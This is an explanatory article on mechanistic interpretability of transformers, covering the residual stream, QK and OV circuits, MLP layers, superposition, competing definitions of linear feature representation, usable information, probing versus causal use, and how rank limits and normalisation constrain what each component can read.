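# Which features each part of a transformer can read: MLP layers, QK circuits and OV circuits

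## The parts of a transformer and what passes between them

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use it. These models take a text and output a probability for each token that could come next.

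Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers usually describe the inside of a model in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a name", that takes a value on each input. A transformer has several kinds of component, and because of how they exchange information, one kind can sometimes use a feature that another cannot, even when the feature is present in the model's internal state.

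### The residual stream

The model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, from a table of embeddings. Each position in the text keeps its own vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer holds two sorts of component: a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and after them a multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer. Each component computes a new vector of length $d$ and adds it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At position $i$, after layer $\ell$, it is

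$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_i^{k} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{k}\right),$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_i^k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_i^k$ are the vectors that the heads and the MLP layer of layer $k$ have added at that position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the total into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores to probabilities.

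A text of a thousand tokens has a thousand residual-stream vectors at every depth. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. Each MLP layer applies the same weights at each position separately.

The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel. A component reads from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding. Whatever one component adds stays in the sum unless a later one adds its negative, so layer 20 can use something that layer 3 wrote without help from the layers between. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons may clear out old information. This would be useful because many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. The stream has a few hundred dimensions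 in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

Some of the newest models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual streams, which learned weights mix into one vector of length $d$ before each layer reads it. In announcing its K3 model, Kimi (2026) describes a mechanism that retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that the mechanism uses attention scores as weights and adds an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use. Almost all the interpretability research on what components can read concerns models that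 use the plain sum.

### One token through one layer

Attention heads usually gather features at one position, and an MLP layer then combines them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge". Attention heads gather the features "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" at the token "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the bridge itself.

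An attention head has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a vector from $d$ numbers to $d_h$, often 64 or 128. The output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to $d$ numbers again. For the position $i$ that receives information (the query position) and each position $j$ that might supply it (a key position), the head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

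The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The sums run only over positions up to $i$ because the model predicts text from left to right. Finally, the head multiplies the weighted sum of the value vectors by $W_O$ and adds the result, $W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, to the stream at position $i$.

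Suppose that at "Bridge" the scores for "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" are 1, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. Most of what this head writes at "Bridge" therefore comes from the position of "Gate", where an earlier layer may already have recorded that "Golden" came just before. The other heads in the layer do the same with their own matrices, and the model adds up all their outputs. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a common textbook description, which stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix.

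The MLP layer comes next. It reads the stream with the heads' outputs already in it and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each row of the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its row with the stream, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. In the original transformer this was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output as a sum over neurons: each neuron contributes its column of the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by its activation. For example, a neuron's row might pick up "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", each with value 1 when present, and its bias might be −1. With both present, the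 neuron outputs $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. With only one or neither, ReLU gives 0. The neuron's column in $W_{\text{out}}$ can then write "Golden Gate Bridge" into the stream for later layers to read.

These equations leave out normalisation. Before a component reads the stream, current models rescale the vector to a standard size, and some also subtract its mean. This is equivalent to applying a linear map and a scaling factor. Researchers usually merge the linear map into the matrix that follows. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so it changes from input to input.

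### Why a head splits into two circuits

Putting the definitions of $q$, $k$ and $v$ back into the formulas brings out a structure that the step-by-step version hides:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

The four matrices appear only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from the attended position and how it writes that to the destination. Nobody multiplies the matrices out to run a model, because the products are far too big to be efficient. The QK circuit passes only a single number, $a_{ij}$, to the OV circuit for each pair of positions.

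To justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the models they studied, which had attention heads but no MLP layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens (normalisation aside), so all of a head's nonlinearity is in its attention weights.

The split also causes mistakes in trained one-layer models. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit matches "in" and "at" to the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", whether the head is attending from "in" or from "at".

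### Features as directions

The most common working assumption about how features sit in the stream is that each has a direction. If feature $k$ has the value $f_k$ on some input, its contribution to the vector is $f_k u_k$, where $u_k$ is its feature vector, and the whole stream is roughly the sum

$$x \approx \sum_k f_k u_k.$$

Only the step from feature values to the vector is linear here, and the values can depend on the text in very complicated ways. Usage of the word "feature" varies a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for the structure inside the model and "concept" for what that structure represents.

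Feature vectors don't have to line up with the individual coordinates of the stream. If someone rotated the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same, so no coordinate is special. This doesn't hold for the neurons inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of this assumption, that some features are directions. Simple linear classifiers can recover many properties from activations, and adding a single vector to the stream can change a model's behaviour predictably. They also list many counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the strong version, that every feature is a direction, as an approximation that holds in some settings.

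A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably has use for many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store the extra features along directions that are nearly at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, and this error is called interference.

For example, three feature vectors in two dimensions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $u_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is −0.5. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the stream with that feature's vector, which gives the following.

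| Features present (value 1) | Stream | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, and a ReLU after the reading removes it. When two are present, the ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half their true value. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so no component can distinguish this input from one with no features present. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, exactly one is present on 13.5% of inputs, and two or more on only 0.7%.

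Small trained networks do find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Networks without a nonlinear step kept only as many features as they had dimensions, and so did networks with a ReLU at the end when most features were present most of the time. When features were sparse, the ReLU networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, were arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature picks up about 0.31 of each neighbour's value. The networks learned a slightly negative bias that reduces these errors.

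The evidence for superposition is less direct in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect under superposition, and researchers have extracted millions of more coherent features from the same activations. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

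### What the stream is linear in

The residual stream is often described as linear because, as these equations show, it is the sum of the vectors that the components have written. It is linear in those vectors, but not in the input tokens or in its own state one layer earlier, a distinction discussed in the essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer 5, the stream after layer 10 contains $v$, but the outputs of layers 6 to 10 also change, in ways that depend on the MLP layers' nonlinear functions and on normalisation. Experiments show that adding vectors often steers a model's behaviour as intended, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

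The essay also objects to saying that components perform a "linear read", because starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function any more linear. The objection is fair when applied to a component's whole output, but a component still cannot respond to differences that its first matrix sends to zero. The essay notes that this doesn't limit a component whose matrix loses nothing, which can happen in an MLP layer with more neurons than the stream has dimensions. It does limit an attention head, which projects thousands of dimensions down to 64 or 128.

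The parts also differ in what they do after applying the matrix. The QK circuit multiplies the vectors of two positions together to produce one score. The OV circuit passes on a linear transformation of what it reads, and an MLP layer puts thousands of weighted sums through a nonlinear function. At a given position they all read the same vector, apart from what the heads add just before the MLP layer reads it, yet they cannot all use the same features.

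## What it means for a feature to have been computed

To compare what the parts of a transformer can use, we need a test for whether a feature is available at a given point in the model. A transformer is deterministic, so the text determines everything that layer 30 will compute, and so do the embeddings that the model looks up before its first layer. We therefore can't test whether a feature is available by checking whether the information is present.

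Researchers ran into this problem with probes. A probe is a model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked how much any probe could learn from the language model BERT. They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about the part of speech as the sentence does. A larger probe only gives a better estimate of that amount. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds grammar in the vectors and one that learns grammar for itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how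 easy information is to extract.

### How the answer depends on the probe

The neuron that combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" computes their AND, which is 1 only when both features are present. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be 1 when these features are present and 0 when they are absent. Whether the AND was already in the stream before the neuron read it depends on the probe used to test for it. A probe that takes a dot product and adds a constant can only approximate the AND. A probe that ends in a ReLU can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$, which is exactly the AND, so by that test the neuron added nothing. A probe with several layers would find the AND even earlier, before the model had computed $b_1$ and $b_2$.

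Three interpretability researchers considered an extreme case of this in informal notes published in 2024. Suppose a probe may have the same architecture as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, minus the embedding and unembedding, with a dot product at the end. If the probe's weights are set to GPT-3's own, it can start from the token embeddings and reproduce anything that a linear probe can read in GPT-3's last layer. Everything GPT-3 computes would then count as computed before its first layer. A useful definition has to restrict the probe, and different restrictions give different answers about when a feature has been computed.

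### Definitions of linear representation

Most definitions allow little more than a dot product. Below, $x(t)$ is the stream vector at some position when the model reads text $t$, $T$ is the set of texts considered, and $f_k(t)$ is the value of feature $k$, here always 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of those notes, distinguishes three definitions.

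Feature $k$ is linearly separable if some read-off vector $r_k$ gives every text with the feature a higher reading than every text without it:

$$r_k \cdot x(t) < r_k \cdot x(t') \quad \text{whenever } f_k(t) = 0 \text{ and } f_k(t') = 1.$$

Researchers test for this, at least approximately, by training a linear classifier on activations. The gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small.

Feature $k$ is ε-linearly represented if a dot product plus a constant gives its value with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every text:

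$$\left| r_k \cdot x(t) + c_k - f_k(t) \right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \in T.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, the feature is also linearly separable, with a gap of at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

ReLU-linear representation applies to a whole list of features $F = (f_1, \dots, f_m)$. A matrix $R$, whose rows are the read-off vectors, must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\big\| F(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(R\,x(t)) \big\|_2 < \varepsilon.$$

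This definition follows the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where a ReLU removes negative interference. The definition averages the error over texts, so a reading can satisfy it and still be badly wrong on a rare text.

The three feature vectors that point to the corners of a triangle show how the definitions differ. If at most one feature is ever present, a ReLU removes all the interference, so the features are ReLU-linearly represented with no error. Without the ReLU, the best dot product plus a constant is off by up to 1/6, or up to 1/3 if two features can be present together. Each feature is linearly separable in both cases.

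A rival notion concerns how the model writes features, and requires the stream to be exactly the sum of feature vectors $\sum_k f_k(t)\,u_k$. Elhage and colleagues treated features written this way as also easy to read, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two claims, calling them linear representation and linear accessibility. They illustrate the difference with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the feature vectors are $u_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Taking the dot product with $u_{\text{cat}}$ to read "cat" also picks up 0.6 of "happy". The read-off vector $(1, -0.75)$ reads "cat" perfectly, giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The two feature vectors don't need to be at right angles, as long as each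 read-off vector is at right angles to the other feature's vector.

A vector can also be an exact sum of feature vectors even though no reader can recover those features from it, as when the triangle's three vectors cancel. Garg and colleagues prove that in other cases a nonlinear method can recover the features but a linear one cannot, which limits how many features a linear reader can use.

Conversely, a component can read features that no component wrote. If the stream holds $b_1$, $b_2$ and their AND on three separate axes, the read-off vector $(1, 1, -1)$ gives the OR of $b_1$ and $b_2$ exactly, even though no component computed the OR and gave it a vector.

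The literature often calls all of these claims "the linear representation hypothesis". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how to formulate it. Some researchers mean that each feature has a one-dimensional direction, and others mean that features add and scale as vectors do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim is well defined only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. They give the example of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. A disc's colour follows from whether it belongs to the player to move and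 which colour that player has, but combining those two facts takes a nonlinear step.

### Why accuracy matters for the next layer

Hänni and colleagues prefer ε-linear representation because later layers can build on it. Suppose two features are ε-linearly represented, and let $s$ be the sum of their readings, constants included. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ then gives their AND with an error below $2\varepsilon$, because each reading is off by less than $\varepsilon$ and a ReLU never enlarges an error. Subtracting this neuron from a second one, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, gives their OR with the same error bound.

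Separable features don't guarantee this. In Hänni and colleagues' example, the activations fill a square, with coordinates $p$ and $q$ between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is present when $p > 0$ and feature 2 when $q > 0$, so both are linearly separable. Both features are present at $(0.001, 0.5)$, but only feature 2 is present at $(-0.001, 0.5)$. An MLP layer with finite weights gives nearly equal outputs for nearly equal inputs, so no reading of its output can be near 1 on one side of the boundary and near 0 on the other for points close enough to it. Therefore, no MLP layer can represent the AND of the two features with an error below 1/2.

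Hänni and colleagues claim something stronger, that the AND is not even linearly separable after any MLP layer. This is wrong for their example. Three neurons can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q),$$

which equals the smaller of $p$ and $q$ and is therefore positive exactly when both features are present. The stronger claim does hold if feature 2 also counts as present at $q = 0$. In either case the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small, so the next layer has the same difficulty.

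Even a large gap may not be enough to establish that a feature has been computed, because the AND of two bits is linearly separable before any neuron acts on it, as the third and fourth columns show.

| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | AND | Best linear reading, $(b_1 + b_2)/2 - 1/4$ | Neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
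| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The linear reading is wrong by 1/4 in every row, and no other choice of weights and constant does better. Any function $g$ of this form satisfies

$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1).$$

If $g$ is never wrong by more than $e$, the left side is at least $1 - 2e$ and the right side is at most $2e$, so $e$ must be at least 1/4. For XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, the same argument shows that $e$ must be at least 1/2, and a constant reading of 1/2 achieves that error.

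An error of 1/4 may look harmless, since a threshold at 0.5 still sorts the four cases correctly. The trouble starts when a later computation needs several ANDs. Take four bits and let

$$z = \mathrm{AND}(b_1, b_2) + \mathrm{AND}(b_3, b_4).$$

Adding the best linear readings of the two ANDs gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 - 1)$. All four bits have the same coefficient, so pairing them differently, as in $\mathrm{AND}(b_1, b_3) + \mathrm{AND}(b_2, b_4)$, would give the same formula. The reading is 1/2 both when only $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 1, where $z$ is 1, and when only $b_1$ and $b_3$ are 1, where $z$ is 0.

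Better weights can't fix this. The inputs 1100 and 0011 have $z = 1$, while 1010 and 0101 have $z = 0$. Each pair adds up to 1111, so the values of any linear reading have the same total over both pairs, and the reading can't be higher on both inputs with $z = 1$ than on both inputs with $z = 0$. The OR of the two ANDs is therefore not linearly separable, although each AND is. If two neurons compute the ANDs exactly, $z$ is the sum of their outputs.

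When $k$ readings are added, their errors can add up to $k$ times the error of one. With ten terms, an error of 1/4 in each can produce a total error of 2.5, while an error of 0.01 in each produces at most 0.1. An MLP layer's nonlinear step is valuable because it reduces the error enough for such sums to work. A single layer can do this for far more ANDs at once than it has neurons.

### Computed for which component?

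Dot products need to be accurate because of how MLP neurons use them. Attention heads do other things, so there may be no single answer to whether a feature has been computed. The 2024 notes suggest that a feature might count as computed only for a particular kind of component, when the model represents it in a form that this kind of component can use as an input. MLP layers and attention heads could then have different sets of computed features, and so could the QK and OV circuits within a head.

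The notes leave this as an informal suggestion. Restated as a definition, it might run as follows.

> Let $\mathcal{R}_C$ be the set of readings that a component of kind $C$ can take of the stream before processing them further. The features $f_1, \dots, f_m$ have been computed for $C$, up to error $\varepsilon$ on the texts $T$, if a single reading $g$ in $\mathcal{R}_C$ satisfies $|g_k(x(t)) - f_k(t)| < \varepsilon$ for every feature $k$ and every text $t$ in $T$.

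For short, we say that the features are accessible to the component. For an MLP layer with enough neurons, $\mathcal{R}_C$ contains every function $Wx + c$, so the definition amounts to ε-linear representation. For a QK or OV circuit, $W$ has rank at most $d_h$, the length of the head's query, key and value vectors. If an MLP layer can read a given feature, some head could read it too, but the rank limit matters when one head has to read several hundred features with little error.

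The acceptable error may also depend on the component. A neuron's ReLU can remove small errors, whereas the OV circuit passes on interference together with the features. The QK circuit multiplies readings from two positions, so it can respond to a pair of features, one at each position, even though neither position holds their AND.

The phrase "before it does anything else with them" is important because it excludes the ReLU from $\mathcal{R}_C$. If $\mathcal{R}_C$ included the ReLU, the AND of two bits would count as computed for an MLP layer before that layer had run. The restated definition concerns what a component can take as input, not what it could produce.

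The definition also depends on what a kind of component can read with any choice of weights. A particular head has fixed matrices and may be unable to read a feature that another head of the same size reads easily.

### Usable information

The component-relative proposal closely resembles an idea in information theory. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the standard account of information, an eavesdropper gets as much information about the sender's plans from the encrypted message as from the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, but it is useless to an eavesdropper who can't decrypt it.

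Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, each of which takes $x$ and returns a probability for each value of $f$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any allowed predictor can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(f \mid x) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(f \mid x)\big].$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which seeing $x$ reduces the uncertainty:

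$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to f) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(f) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(f \mid x).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(f)$ is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without using $x$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is Shannon's mutual information, which processing $x$ can never increase. With a restricted $\mathcal{V}$, processing $x$ can create usable information, as decryption does.

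Usable information depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, as the AND of two fair, independent coin flips shows. The Shannon information about the AND is 0.81 bits both before and after the neuron. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear regressions with a fixed error size, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains. $R^2$ rises from 2/3 before the neuron to 1 after it, so the neuron creates usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains logistic regressions with weights of any size, all 0.81 bits are already usable before the neuron, because the AND is linearly separable and large weights push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Choosing between these two families resembles choosing between ε-linear representation and separability.

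Usable information is a quantity averaged over inputs, whereas the component-relative definition gives a yes or no and must hold on every input. An average is easier to measure, and Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate if $\mathcal{V}$ is not too complex. But an average can be high despite failures on rare inputs, and a long computation might depend on those inputs.

Two years before the notes appeared, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) had already proposed, in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, measuring how much information a component could extract by using a probe with exactly that component's architecture. Their probe was an attention head with query and key matrices newly trained to recover a sentence's syntax tree through the attention weights. They estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree.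 The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, a related model, but far less from an untrained network. Forcing the query and key matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect did, lowered the best result to 23 bits.

This experiment measures what an attention head could produce using its softmax. A probe built on the same principle for an MLP layer would include a ReLU, so it would find the AND of two bits in the residual stream before the layer had run. The principle therefore tests for something different from the restated definition, although both match the reader to the component.

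### Computing or cleaning up

The notes describe linear reading as a natural definition for information that a later MLP layer will use, but acknowledge that the case for it is not very strong. According to the notes, the main results should hold under other reasonable definitions, perhaps with small changes to the constructions. Hänni and colleagues add that a full account of how networks work might have to allow some nonlinear features.

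The notes also consider whether being computed is a matter of degree. Perhaps layers gradually clean up representations, making features that were already there in a messier form easier to read. On this view, the neuron that computes an AND lowers the error in reading that AND from 1/4 to 0. The notes do not identify a good measure of cleanliness. The smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the reader and the texts, as every definition here does.

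Some evidence fits this view. Garg and colleagues cite 2016 experiments by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, in which linear classifiers extracted features such as the presence of a cat or dog more easily from deeper layers of vision models. Hänni and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, barely change its output. They regard this as weak evidence that later layers correct errors. Deep networks seem to need some such correction, since an error that doubles with every AND grows from 0.01 to 0.64 in six layers.

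However, features do not always become easier to read in the later layers of a language model. In studies that Lee and colleagues review, linear probes for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. A feature may not need to stay readable once the model has used it.

The cleaning-up view is compatible with the component-relative definition, because an error can fall gradually over many layers and still, at some point, drop below the level that a given component can tolerate.

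### Must the model use the feature?

Some researchers want a stricter test, in which a feature counts only if the model uses it. Pimentel and colleagues saw the need to distinguish features that can be extracted from those the model uses. In their syntax experiment, an attention head could have extracted most of the syntax tree from BERT's vectors, but none of BERT's own heads had attention weights that closely resembled the tree. Several heads might still extract it together.

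Intervention experiments directly test whether a model uses a feature. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the last bracket still open. Linear probes could read nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the probes' directions hardly affected accuracy. Stopping the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

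By the strict test, the model does not seem to use depth. But further interventions on the head's queries and keys suggested that the removed directions help determine where the head attends. The QK circuit may therefore use these directions even though the model can produce its answer without them. Whether a feature is "used" may have to be defined relative to a component as well.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes find little of the relevant information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at an object's position could change the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from these positions, but replacing the activations no longer affected the answer.

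Even if we require that the model use a feature, we still need to restrict the functions that may read it. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by copying part of its internal state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any function, then under mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also reports training flexible nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, using the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The maps passed the intervention test with 100% accuracy, even though these models cannot do the task. Like the GPT-3-sized probe, the map can perform the computation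 that the test attributes to the model.

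## Reading by linear projection: how much fits and what is lost

MLP layers, QK circuits and OV circuits each begin by multiplying the residual stream vector by a matrix, then use the result differently. This multiplication can lose features if the matrix has too few rows to cover the whole stream. It can also lose them because features that share dimensions interfere with one another, however many rows the matrix has.

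### The shapes of the reading matrices

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read, which can't exceed its number of rows or columns. If a matrix of rank 128 reads a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the other 3,968 dimensions make up its null space. The matrix sends every vector in the null space to zero, so adding such a vector to the stream doesn't change the reading.

For example, suppose two features have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a component reads the stream with the single row $(1, 1)$. The reading is 1 when either feature is present alone. Neither feature vector lies in the null space, but their difference, $(1, -1)$, does. The component can therefore detect that one of the features is present, but not which one.

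*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's technical report on a family of open models, describes a model with 8 billion parameters, a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 attention heads per layer. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives the usual head size of 128. Each head has its own query matrix, but each group of four heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so a layer has only eight of each. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, reduces the number of keys and values the model must store while generating text.

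| Matrices in one layer | Rows | Most dimensions they can read | Fewest they leave unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, key or value matrix | 128 | 128 | 3,968 |
| All 32 query matrices | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |
| All 8 key matrices | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| All 8 value matrices | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| One MLP input matrix | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0 |

The value matrices of a layer together read at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions, so no head in that layer can copy the contents of the other 3,072 dimensions to another position. The key matrices may read some of those contents, which can then still influence where the heads attend. The contents also stay in the stream at their own position, where the MLP layer can read them. A later attention layer, with different matrices, may be able to move them to other positions.

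The MLP's input matrix has more rows than columns, so its null space generally contains only the zero vector. It would contain other vectors only if all 14,336 rows lay in a smaller subspace, which has probability zero for randomly chosen weights. Each MLP layer in this model has two input matrices of the same shape and multiplies the readings of one by a nonlinear function of the readings of the other.

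The proportions vary between models. The largest model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) has a 3,072-dimensional stream and 48 query heads of size 128, so its query matrices have 6,144 rows per layer, twice the dimension of the stream. But it has only eight key-value heads, and these again read at most 1,024 dimensions, a third of the stream.

### What one head keeps of a direction

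Few feature vectors are likely to lie entirely inside a head's null space, so a head can usually read a feature to some degree. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions, projected onto 128 of them, keeps on average $128/4096 = 1/32$ of its squared length, or about $\sqrt{1/32} \approx 18\%$ of its length. About 95% of random directions keep between 15% and 20%. If the eight value matrices read separate subspaces, together they keep about half the length of a random direction.

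The head can make up for the lost length by scaling up its readings, but this also magnifies interference, and the projection itself makes interference worse. Two random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. After projection onto 128 dimensions and rescaling to length 1, their dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.088$. If 20 other features are present, each with value 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.07 in the full stream and 0.40 in the head's subspace.

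A head can avoid this extra interference for up to 128 features if the rows of its matrix are exactly those features' read-off vectors. It then reads them as accurately as an MLP layer could. The 18% is therefore a baseline for features that a head has not specialised in.

### The rescaling before the read

To normalise the stream before each read, Ministral 3 and many other current models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

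$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

Once we merge the gains into the reading matrix, the normalisation only rescales $x$ to length $\sqrt{d}$, so a read-off vector $r$ gives the reading $\sqrt{d}\,(r \cdot x)/\|x\|$. Layer normalisation, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which adds the direction with all coordinates equal to the null space of every component.

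The factor $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$ is the same for every feature at a position. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that it scales a feature and the interference from other features equally, so it makes neither easier to pick out. The rescaling does remove the overall length of the stream vector, so $x$ and $2x$ give identical readings.

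Because the factor depends on the whole vector, any feature can change the reading of any other, even one at right angles to it. Suppose each feature adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest. Adding a second feature to a single one lowers the first one's reading by 29%, while adding another to 100 lowers each of their readings by only 0.5%.

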